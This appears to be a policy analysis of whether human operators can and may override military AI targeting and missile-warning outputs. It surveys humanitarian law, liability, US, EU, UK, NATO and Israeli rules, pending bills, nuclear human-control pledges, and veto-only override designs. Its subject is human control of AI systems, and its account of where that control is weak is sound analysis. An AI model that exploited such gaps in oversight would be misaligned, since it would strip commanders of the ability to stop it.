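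If no check is feasible, the reviewer has not broken the duty to verify, but the strike may still be unlawful. There must be reasonable grounds to believe the man is a fighter, and an unexplained score rarely provides them. Even if he is a fighter, the commander must separately judge whether the expected harm to his family and neighbours would be excessive.

If someone has already approved the strike, Article 57(2)(b) requires the pilot to break off the attack on seeing that the man is an elderly neighbour. The duty is less clear if the pilot only feels uneasy, because the rule takes effect when a mistake "becomes apparent". But the presumption of civilian status still applies to new doubts, so the pilot should at least report the concern and ask for a delay if there is time.

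### Refusing a strike

An officer who rejects a lawful target rarely breaks international humanitarian law, which forbids some attacks but does not oblige anyone to attack every lawful target. Shereshevsky explains that armed forces often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they lack the capacity to attack every target. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany worry that targeting software erodes this restraint by identifying far more lawful targets.

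The choice of a replacement target can still be unlawful. Under Article 57(3), a commander choosing between targets that offer a similar military advantage must pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. If an officer lawfully rejects an isolated depot because the software gives no reasons, and the commander instead strikes a similar depot beside a hospital, that strike might be unlawful.

A reviewer whose job is to approve or reject targets does not disobey anyone by rejecting one. If the commander then orders the strike, refusing may be an offence. Under American military law, courts infer that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, and a soldier who disobeys does so at their own risk. A reviewer who is unsure about a target may therefore have to presume both that the person is a civilian and that the order to kill them is lawful. International law does not clearly resolve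 this conflict when the reviewer has a doubt but no proof.

The reviewer must refuse a manifestly unlawful order. After Israeli border police shot dead nearly 50 Arab villagers in 1956 for breaking a curfew they had not known about, an Israeli court compared the illegality of such an order to a black flag flying over it. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which neither the United States nor Israel has joined, a soldier accused of a war crime can rely on superior orders as a defense only if the soldier was legally obliged to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

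Opacity makes an order less likely to look manifestly unlawful. An order to bomb a building with children in the yard plainly looks unlawful, but an order to bomb a building labelled a headquarters by the software looks like thousands of others. An order to strike everyone on a list without any checks would be much easier to recognise as unlawful, because the instruction to skip the checks is itself unlawful wherever checks are feasible.

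A software output cannot be an order, because orders come from a superior or a government. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, note that responsibility for legal decisions rests with humans and cannot pass to a machine. A soldier therefore cannot plead superior orders on the basis of a software recommendation to strike. But if a commander orders staff to treat every recommendation as binding, or lets software send instructions in the commander's name, those are the commander's orders, and the commander is responsible for them.

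### Self-defence after a false missile warning

The duty to verify a target provides limited protection against acting on a false missile warning, because planners can confirm years in advance that a missile silo is a military target, and it remains one even if the warning of an attack from it is false. The law of self-defence determines whether a country may launch at all.

Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that an attack has begun once missiles are in flight. They disagree about whether the right extends to a government that reasonably but wrongly believes missiles are coming.

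On a strict reading, the government has no right to use force because no attack occurred. The International Court of Justice gave this view some support in 2003, in a case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms. It required the United States to prove that Iran had attacked first, and found the evidence insufficient. However, the court was not deciding whether an honest mistake could justify force.

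Others would judge a government as the law judges a commander, by what was reasonable on the information at the time, because leaders can't wait for certainty when missiles may land in minutes. But if a mistaken launch were fully lawful, the country it hit might have no right to defend itself, even though it had done nothing wrong. A compromise would avoid this by sparing leaders punishment for a reasonable mistake while still holding that their state acted unlawfully and owes compensation. This seems the most defensible position, though it is not settled law.

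The International Court of Justice could have answered this question in the Vincennes case, which Iran brought against the United States. The United States maintained that the ship had acted in self-defence. The two governments settled in 1996, before any judgment, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

Even under the more lenient test, a launch on a single unexplained warning would be hard to defend. A reasonable government would know that false warnings have happened before and would ask whether an independent sensor confirmed the attack. The law on nuclear weapons is also uncertain. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether their use would be lawful when a state's survival was at stake.

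Air-defence crews also have a duty to verify their targets, because the treaty's definition of "attacks" includes defensive ones. They must take reasonable precautions to establish that a radar track is not an airliner. A crew that shoots at a track it wrongly believes to be a missile may have acted reasonably if it had only seconds to decide. Its commanders may still have acted unreasonably by leaving the crew without the means to check.

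### Who is liable for a bad recommendation?

An operator who follows a bad recommendation is usually hard to convict of a war crime. The ICC requires intent and knowledge, and a person who honestly believed the target was a fighter did not intend to attack a civilian. The judges in the Galić case held that recklessness is enough for the crime of attacking civilians. By that standard, an operator might be guilty if they knew that about one recommended target in ten was wrong and approved them all without caring which. An operator who knew nothing about the error rate would be much harder to convict. Military courts can also punish negligence under national law, for instance as dereliction of duty.

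The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows that criminal law may do little about an error in a target list. American planners meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong location, and three people died. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor concluded that the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible, because another agency had given them the wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and the United States paid compensation to China and the victims' families. People who rely on faulty software when deciding on a strike might well make the same defence.

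Commanders can be liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If every reviewer made an honest mistake, there may be no such crime, even if the commander caused the mistakes by allowing only 20 seconds to review each target. Prosecutors would then have to show that the commander's own decisions were criminal, such as continuing to use a system after learning that it regularly marked aid workers as targets. A commander who ignored warnings would be easier to convict than one who never asked for test results.

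State responsibility is the simplest to establish. Under Article 91 of the treaty, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and must pay compensation where the case demands it. This doesn't require proof that any individual had a guilty mind, and a state cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software. Enforcement is difficult because victims can rarely sue a foreign state in its courts or their own, and few international courts can hear the case without that state's consent.

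Victims therefore depend heavily on the attacking state to investigate itself. The Israeli Supreme Court's ruling on targeted killings, *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government*, required the military to examine each case beforehand and an independent investigation to examine it afterwards. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) argues that recent cuts have stripped the American military of its capacity to investigate unlawful attacks. Software can make investigation harder, and Blanchard and Bruun expect it to be difficult to trace which data, designers and users produced a given output. If nobody recorded what the reviewer saw and how long they looked at it, investigators may be unable to tell whether the reviewer skipped a feasible check or had none available.

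## What do current rules let operators do?

The law of armed conflict requires planners to check their targets, but each army decides what its reviewers see on the screen and whether to support those who reject a recommendation. National policies, doctrine and diplomatic statements address some of what the law leaves open. The important questions about each are whether it covers decision support or only weapons, whether it gives a particular person the power to disregard an output, whether that person must be able to understand the output, and whether it protects someone who refuses to follow the output.

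### A civilian law with an override

The most explicit override power in current law, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, does not apply to armed forces. The Act, adopted in 2024, applies this article to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps the police assess evidence. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret an output correctly, and decide in any particular situation to "disregard, override or reverse" it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

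The rule is stricter for software that identifies people remotely, such as by their faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The EU or a member state can lift this requirement for police and border authorities if it considers the requirement disproportionate.

Article 14 covers an overseer's ability and permission to override, but it does not protect an overseer whose override turns out to be mistaken. Its requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives developers some room to do less.

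The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, partly because, according to its preamble, international law is a more suitable framework for lethal force. International law imposes general duties to verify targets and cancel unlawful attacks, but it has no equivalent of the Act's Article 14, which requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to override their output. European officers who use software to screen targets therefore have a less explicit power to reject its output than officials who use software to screen job applicants.

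### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon last revised the directive in January 2023 and left its core unchanged, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

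The directive does not require a human to approve every shot, though people often read it that way. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every situation. It added that the rule does not require manual control of the weapon, and that people can exercise their judgment earlier, when they decide how, when, where and why to use it. An officer who knows what is flying nearby and switches an air-defence battery to automatic fire may therefore satisfy the directive, even though nobody then approves each launch.

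The directive does contain some firmer requirements. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's interface easily, see the weapon's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or prompt for further input. "Operator-supervised" weapons must let a person halt an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

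These rules give an operator information about the weapon's condition but not about the basis for its output. A crew could see that the radar works and the launcher is armed without learning why the software classified an aircraft as a missile. The officers in 1979 had the same problem when NORAD reported high "system confidence".

The directive also leaves out most decision support. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that a person has selected, includes functions such as cueing possible targets to the operator. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover software that sends a ranked target list from a headquarters to a gun unit. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need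 an Overhaul* proposes tightening the existing definitions instead.

The CSIS proposal would apply the directive's interface and testing rules to systems like Maven, which would benefit their operators. It might not require senior officials to review those systems, as the directive does for some weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, and a targeting program that sends every recommendation to a person would probably count as semi-autonomous.

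President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

### Principles for all military AI

The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, cover decision support, and two of them are relevant to human override. Under the "traceable" principle, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and its methods and data sources should be open to audit. Under the "governable" principle, people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

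Neither principle helps much with a single doubtful target. Even if an auditor can trace how developers built a model, an analyst still cannot find out why it marked a particular truck. An analyst who doubts one truck in a list of 200 would be unlikely to deactivate the whole system just to reject that target, and would need a superior's permission to do so.

The principles are also weakly enforced. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for putting them into practice, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 Congress's auditors reported on how ten AI projects had applied the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most projects had taken at least initial steps, but four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets,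 and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use.

Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The auditors' other finding applies to the whole department. The division that helps teach staff about the guidelines received permission in 2023 to hire ten people but had filled three posts by February 2026. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said of the tenets' status, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day."

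### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint targeting doctrine is the Pentagon's official procedure for deciding what to fire at, so it applies to people who review targeting recommendations from software. The military revised it in April 2026 without announcing the change or releasing the text. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report.

According to a new chapter on the future of targeting, humans currently initiate actions, but practice will move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and perhaps to fully autonomous systems if the speed of war and enemy AI require it. Under human monitoring, an action would go ahead if the reviewer ran out of time, as it would with an autonomous weapon.

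But other passages say that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and that commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing, whatever automated tool they use. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting warns that automation cannot replace human thinking. The chapter acknowledges that AI-enhanced decisions need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

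The doctrine expects AI to corroborate collected information by comparing target data from several platforms. Agreement among the platforms would be much weaker evidence if the same software had also interpreted the data from each one.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine is about the future. But a commander's responsibility for a strike does not by itself give the analyst two levels below any power to stop it, and nothing in Bloomberg's account of the doctrine gives the analyst that power.

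### The presidential memorandum

The June order to update the directive is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers all use of AI in national security, including decision support. Agencies must ensure that their systems are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, but it does not specify who must have that ability. A system would seem to meet the definition if engineers could patch it the following week, even if the officer at the screen could not intervene.

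The memorandum does not require users to understand an AI output, and it has no provision on disregarding one. It does order a training curriculum on the capabilities and limits of AI, and standard methods of testing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. The passage on commanders' accountability mainly concerns privacy, free speech and other civil liberties, so it adds little to commanders' existing duties when they choose targets.

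The memorandum also reduces the influence of suppliers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered vendors in January to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon took coercive action against the company. Under the memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The government has good reason to want this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a system during a battle, but it leaves the limits on military AI almost entirely to the Pentagon's own rules and to Congress.

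### Bills in Congress

Congress has not yet passed a general law on human judgment in targeting. The closest it has come is the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which the committee finished in June. Most of the draft's AI provisions follow the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

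The committee's text would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and make the phrase more specific. According to Liang, systems would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or terminate, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would also prohibit applying lethal force without such judgment.

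The draft also borrows from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. Kelly's amendment would block the elimination of human involvement even if the Pentagon weakened its directive, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). His bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is more detailed about what operators need. It covers any "artificial intelligence capability" of the Pentagon as well as autonomous weapons. Operators would receive enough information about a system's "decision logic" to understand and oversee it, and would take regular tests in identifying targets by hand.

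The main weakness of Kelly's bill is its qualifications. The design requirements apply "to the maximum extent practicable", and operators get the power to intervene only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could build a weapon that acts too fast for anyone to interrupt, then argue that intervention is not appropriate for that design.

It is also the only American text here with a protection clause, which would let operators report concerns about a system's reliability or interface "without fear of reprisal". The clause would protect an analyst who told superiors that Maven's confidence scores were misleading, but it does not expressly protect one who rejected a target for that reason. The existing Military Whistleblower Protection Act is similarly limited. It covers reports of wrongdoing, not operational decisions. Liang's summary of the committee's draft does not mention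 the clause.

Kelly would also set up a central record of incidents, modelled on aviation's reporting systems. It would include cases where a system selected the wrong target, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed". Successful overrides would therefore be recorded, as they seldom have been. The committee's draft includes a repository that would also track near misses.

Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), comes closest to the language of Article 14. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise or recommend targets or courses of action. The weapons' technology and data would have to be explainable "to the greatest extent possible" to personnel with the necessary clearance. Under the bill, testing "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment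 and "can reject or challenge suggestions or recommendations", so a program office could skip those checks.

Schiff's bill would give a "designated commander" ultimate discretion over each use of force, no matter how much AI contributed. It defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. That officer may be far from the screen and see only a summary, so the bill is clearer about who is accountable for a strike than about who can stop it.

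A bipartisan House bill from July would require a human decision-maker or meaningful human oversight for any intentionally lethal strike by an AI-enabled weapon (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). But witnesses at a September hearing told Congress that human approval may not ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

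None of these provisions was law in early December. The House committee's version of the defence bill is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. In mid-November, after the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, mainly because of disputes over spending and Iran. The AI provisions have some Republican support, since the majority accepted them into the committee's base text, but they could fail with the rest of the bill or be dropped when the two chambers reconcile their versions.

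### Britain, NATO and Israel

Britain's published rules have the strongest wording on the need to understand AI systems. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, issued in November 2024, covers the department's use of AI generally, including in weapons. It implements five principles from 2022, one of which requires relevant individuals to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems "and their outputs", with the means of understanding built into the design. The American "traceable" principle concerns the technology and how developers built it. Each part of the British defence organisation must have a senior officer responsible for AI ethics.

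The rule's effect then depends on who counts as a relevant individual. If it means the engineer who approved the software, the rule does not help the analyst. If it means the person deciding on the target, the rule would be hard to satisfy with any model whose outputs nobody can reliably explain. Britain avoids this difficulty by using the word "appropriately", much as the United States does.

NATO's members agreed in 2021 on six principles for military AI, including explainability and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They apply to the version of Maven that NATO bought in 2025 and uses in its operational command. Like the American principles, the NATO principles concern the system as a whole and leave each member to work out what an operator may do.

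Israel's stated policy is the most specific about what a person must do. In 2024 the Israeli military said its directives require analysts to examine each identified target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. This presumably means analysts can reject a target. But the directives are not public, and the anonymous accounts of 20-second checks describe a very different practice. The policy would be more convincing if the military published how long the examinations take and how often analysts reject a target.

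| Rule | Covers decision support? | Who can reject or stop what? | What must people understand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Only as part of a weapon | Operators of some weapons can halt an engagement | The interface and the weapon's status |
| US AI principles (2020) | Yes | Unspecified people can deactivate a misbehaving system | The technology and how it works |
| US targeting doctrine (2026) | Yes | Commanders decide priorities, effects and timing | No requirement reported |
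| US presidential memorandum (2026) | Yes | Agencies must be able to take corrective action | No requirement |
| British JSP 936 (2024) | Yes | People must have defined means of control | Systems and outputs, "appropriately" |
| NATO principles (2021) | Yes | Unspecified people can deactivate a misbehaving system | AI applications, "appropriately" |
| Israeli stated policy (2024) | Yes | Analysts must verify each target | No public requirement |

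None of the seven, in its public form, expressly protects a person who rejects an output and turns out to be wrong.

### International talks

The Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision support as well as weapons. It calls on states to provide training against automation bias, make methods and data auditable by defence personnel, and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. These commitments are not binding, and they are nearly the same as those in the American principles on which Washington based the declaration.

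Support for such texts has weakened among the most powerful states. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" at the 2024 summit in Seoul, though China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final document, which affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China declined to sign.

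Human Rights Watch criticises these initiatives for vague talk of "responsibility" that may obscure duties states already have. The criticism is fair for much of the language, but the commitment to train people to guard against automation bias is specific enough for an outsider to check.

The UN has separate talks on autonomous weapons and on military AI. Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. Their mandate was to prepare elements of an agreement by consensus and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The consensus rule lets any one state block a result. The working definition in their drafts covers weapons that identify or select targets and engage them without human intervention. The talks therefore exclude decision-support systems, even if the person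 approving the recommendations only clicks to approve them.

The General Assembly's resolution 80/58 opened a second track that does include decision support. It led to informal exchanges, not negotiations, in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch used them to call for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states guarantee, among other things, that systems are explainable and work at a speed and scale within their users' cognitive capacities.

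The demand about speed and scale addresses the problem of time, which most official texts ignore. The moratorium would be hard to enforce because of the word "basis". Israel already denies that its tools are the sole basis for identifying targets, and the Pentagon denies that AI selects them, so both could claim to comply without changing anything.

### Nuclear decisions and nuclear warnings

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Some of these promises cover only the decision to launch, while others also cover the warning that precedes it.

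| Date | Text | What humans are to control |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | Actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions |
| 2022 | Joint statement by the United States, Britain and France | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| September 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action | The same |
| October 2024 | Biden administration's framework for AI in national security | The same, for the president's decisions |
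| November 2024 | Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | The execution of the president's decisions, through "positive human actions" |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution | Nuclear command, control and communications systems that use AI |
| June 2026 | Senate committee's defence bill (pending) | The decision to launch or detonate |

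The word "informing" matters because a missile warning informs a president that an attack may be under way. A system that sent alerts to the president without any person examining them would violate the 2022 wording, but not the wording that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on in Lima.

U.S. policy has been moving away from the broader wording. The first version of the Political Declaration, in February 2023, included it, but the final version that November had no nuclear provision. Biden's framework of October 2024 prohibited removing a human from actions critical to informing the president's nuclear decisions. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded the underlying Biden memorandum "and associated guidance", which seems to include the framework. A classified annex may contain a replacement.

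American law retains only a statement of policy, in the 2025 defence act, that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out the president's decision requires positive human action. That principle covers the steps after the decision. The Senate committee's draft would add a firm prohibition on letting AI decide to launch, but it omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting. Schiff's bill would restore the broader protection by prohibiting the removal of humans from actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions.

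The UN resolution of December 2025 goes furthest because it covers command, control and communications systems, which include early warning. More than 110 states supported it, but the United States and Russia voted against it, and such resolutions are not binding. Russia also did not join the Western statement of 2022 or the Lima understanding, so no joint promise covers the country with the largest nuclear arsenal.

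Even the broader wording commits a government only to keeping a person involved. A duty officer who forwards every alert within seconds is involved in informing the president. The power to hold an alert back, mark it as doubtful or require confirmation from a second sensor comes from the warning centres' operating procedures, which are mostly secret and which a government can rewrite without breaking any public commitment. The understanding between Biden and Xi would permit a single model to merge the infrared and radar data into one alert that no officer could check against the raw signals, as long as a human leader then decided whether to launch.

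## Should operators be as free to override toward force as toward restraint?

The EU's AI Act gives civilian overseers the power to "disregard, override or reverse" a system's output. In military use, the same power would cover two very different acts, deleting a truck from a target list and striking a truck that the software marked as civilian. Military rules mostly deal with stopping a system and rarely mention using force when the system advises against it.

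*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a design for armed robots with very different controls for overriding toward force and toward restraint. The robot's software grants itself permission to fire only if the mission's rules call for an attack and no law of war forbids it. An operator acting alone can cancel that permission immediately, without reading any explanation. In *Communications of the ACM*, Arkin compares this control to a big red button that says "don't shoot".

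To fire when the software has blocked the shot, the operator must read and tick off each rule the shot would break. A second person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, must also enter a code, and the system then reports the event to lawyers and higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues suspected it might be wiser to leave out this override, so that the system could "only err on the side of not firing."

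Their logic treats an override as a signal to reverse whatever the software has decided, which is a weakness. If the software cancelled its own permission just as the operator pressed the button to stop it, the override would restore that permission. The rule about a second person should catch this, but a stop command that always means stop would be safer.

### The case for a veto only

Nobody can undo a wrong strike, but a commander can often correct a wrong refusal by looking again and striking the next day. If the school at Minab had really been a Revolutionary Guard building, a reviewer who wrongly held back the strike would probably have delayed the campaign only briefly, because the building could not move. The law also rarely obliges anyone to attack a lawful target, so a mistaken refusal is seldom a crime.

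The arithmetic supports the same conclusion, even when the reviewer is less accurate than the software. Suppose software classifies vehicles as military or civilian, and 95 per cent of its verdicts of each kind are right. A reviewer looking at the same pictures is right 80 per cent of the time, and the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the software's.

| Software's verdict on 1,000 vehicles | Reviewer disagrees and is right | Reviewer disagrees and is wrong | Result of acting on every disagreement |
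|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 40 | 190 | Spares 40 civilian vehicles and lets 190 military ones go |
| Civilian | 40 | 190 | Hits 40 military vehicles and 190 civilian ones |

The reviewer is equally unreliable in both rows. By the earlier action-threshold formula, vetoing all 230 strikes in the upper row is worthwhile if hitting a civilian vehicle is more than 4.75 times as bad as letting a military one go, which many commanders would accept. Striking all 230 vehicles in the lower row is worthwhile only if letting a military vehicle go is more than 4.75 times as bad as hitting a civilian one. Few commanders would think letting a truck go is that bad, and the presumption of civilian status would forbid the strikes anyway, since each vehicle has only a 17 per cent chance of being military.

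A veto-only rule also guards against bad motives. Arkin and colleagues tried their software on a scenario based on footage of an Apache helicopter whose pilot was told to kill a wounded man. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* describes a hypothetical drone that detects women and children near its target and calls off the attack. Such a safeguard would do little to stop an angry operator who could switch it off alone.

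### When holding fire is the irreversible mistake

Delay is harmless only while the operator can still act afterwards. An air-defence crew that wrongly dismisses a missile may be dead within seconds, as the 37 deaths aboard USS Stark show. The crew of USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake and shot down an airliner. Neither mistake can be undone, so irreversibility does not settle which way such a crew should lean.

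The direction of the override matters less than what the track could be if it is not a missile. If the only other possibilities are debris or a radar fault, firing at worst wastes an interceptor, while holding fire risks the crew, so firing is the cautious choice unless interceptors are short. If the track could be an airliner, the crew has a strong reason to wait.

A veto-only rule would also prevent a crew from firing when the software misses a threat. The software might classify an unfamiliar type of drone as harmless while the crew watches it dive towards them. They need to be able to fire against the system's advice, and if they first had to find a superior with a second code, the drone could hit them before they got approval.

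Even a justified veto can be dangerous in a fight between autonomous weapons. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes a weapon that has started engaging targets beyond those a person first selected, while the enemy's autonomous weapon keeps fighting until it destroys its opponent. The operator has a "right (or duty)" to stop the malfunctioning weapon, but doing so may leave friendly troops undefended. The paper calls for guidelines on when a person may intervene, and a general preference for restraint does not provide them.

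Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, goes further in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, arguing that most proposed restrictions on such weapons would probably put additional lives at risk. That may be true of a ban on automatic missile defence, but it does not follow for a veto over planned strikes, where no one's life depends on a decision within seconds.

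### Deterrence and Major Hering

Nuclear deterrence raises a different objection because it depends on what an enemy expects. If an enemy knew that officers habitually dismissed warnings, it might conclude that a first strike would go unanswered. Falcone and colleagues point out that an enemy could also tamper with warning data while attacking, hoping that an uncertain president would do nothing.

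Their proposed remedy is the delayed order described earlier. An enemy gains little by creating doubt if it expects retaliation after its warheads land. Deterrence therefore requires forces and communications that can survive an attack, but it does not require officers to believe every alarm. The objection is much stronger for a country whose weapons or leaders could not survive.

The American armed forces have nevertheless denied discretion to the people who turn the keys. The best-known example is Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in the Vietnam War and began training as a missile launch officer in 1973. As Hering recalls in Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), the course covered the safeguards against a rogue crew member in detail. Two officers decoded each order separately, compared results and had to turn their keys together. The course did not cover any check on the president.

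After a class that touched on pre-emptive strikes, Hering asked the instructor about such checks, and the instructor asked him to put the question in writing. Hering wrote that he would turn his key if ordered, but with "a conflict of conscience", because he could not know whether the order was lawful. The Air Force removed him from the course about six days before graduation.

A military judge offered to tear up the question and forget it, but Hering still wanted an answer. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) reports the official position that knowing how to recognise a lawful launch order was beyond his "need to know". Hering answered that he did need to know, "because I am a human being." The Air Force withheld his promotion, stopped him flying, removed his security clearance and forced him to retire after he exhausted his appeals.

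General Russell Dougherty, who headed the Strategic Air Command, said instead that the record showed Hering had attached a personal condition to every promise to turn the keys, such as believing the launch was legal or necessary. Hering told Radiolab he had never said this. The letter Hering read out supports him, though it is only part of the record.

Sonya McMullen, a missile officer from 1997 to 2001, explained to Radiolab why such conditions would alarm the Air Force. She said deterrence fails if the other side does not believe the United States will respond in kind.

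A better argument than credibility for limiting a launch crew's discretion is that the crew can't tell whether an order is justified. Hering's question concerned a human order, but a crew receiving one is in much the same position as someone with an opaque output. The codes authenticate the order without giving the reasons for it, and the crew sees neither the sensor data nor the intelligence. It would therefore be as likely to refuse a launch based on a real attack as one based on a false warning. One crew's refusal would also change little, because most others would fire.

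This is a good reason to give the power to doubt to people who have evidence, but it assumes that somebody above the crew can use that power. William Perry, defence secretary from 1994 to 1997, told Radiolab that nobody has the right to countermand the president's decision and that the president need not consult anyone. James Schlesinger, defence secretary in Richard Nixon's last year as president, reportedly sent word that commanders should check any "unusual orders" from Nixon with him first. Because that check was improvised, the Air Force could hardly have taught it to Hering as a safeguard.

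The credibility argument is also weaker for the pre-emptive strikes that prompted his question, because a check on striking first does not make retaliation any less certain. Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey proposed requiring a declaration of war from Congress before a nuclear first strike. McMullen liked the idea of checks but worried that this one would make adversaries doubt American resolve. Her worry is reasonable where allies rely on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first, but it does not apply to retaliation.

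The Air Force could have limited launch crews' discretion without punishing a trainee for asking a question. Other trainees would have learned from the case to keep their doubts to themselves.

### Should people defer to a more accurate system?

Free override also looks unwise if the system is better than its users. The philosopher Joseph Raz developed the general argument as a theory of authority, and Parry and Viehoff examine it in connection with the laws of war in *Instrumental Authority and Its Challenges*. On Raz's account, an adviser normally has authority over people if they would do what they have reason to do more successfully by following its directions than by relying on their own judgment. An adviser that sometimes makes mistakes can still meet this condition.

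The argument is strongest when users cannot tell which recommendations are the exceptions. If they disagree with the adviser but cannot tell who is mistaken, overriding it will usually make things worse. In the vehicle example, following the software produces 50 mistakes per 1,000 vehicles, while following the reviewer's judgment produces 200.

Still, that count treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a wrong strike is more than 4.75 times as bad as a wrong refusal, letting the less accurate reviewer veto strikes gives a better result, even though the reviewer cannot tell which 40 of the 230 disputed strikes are wrong. The case for deferring to the system is therefore much stronger when an operator wants to fire against its advice than when an operator wants to hold fire.

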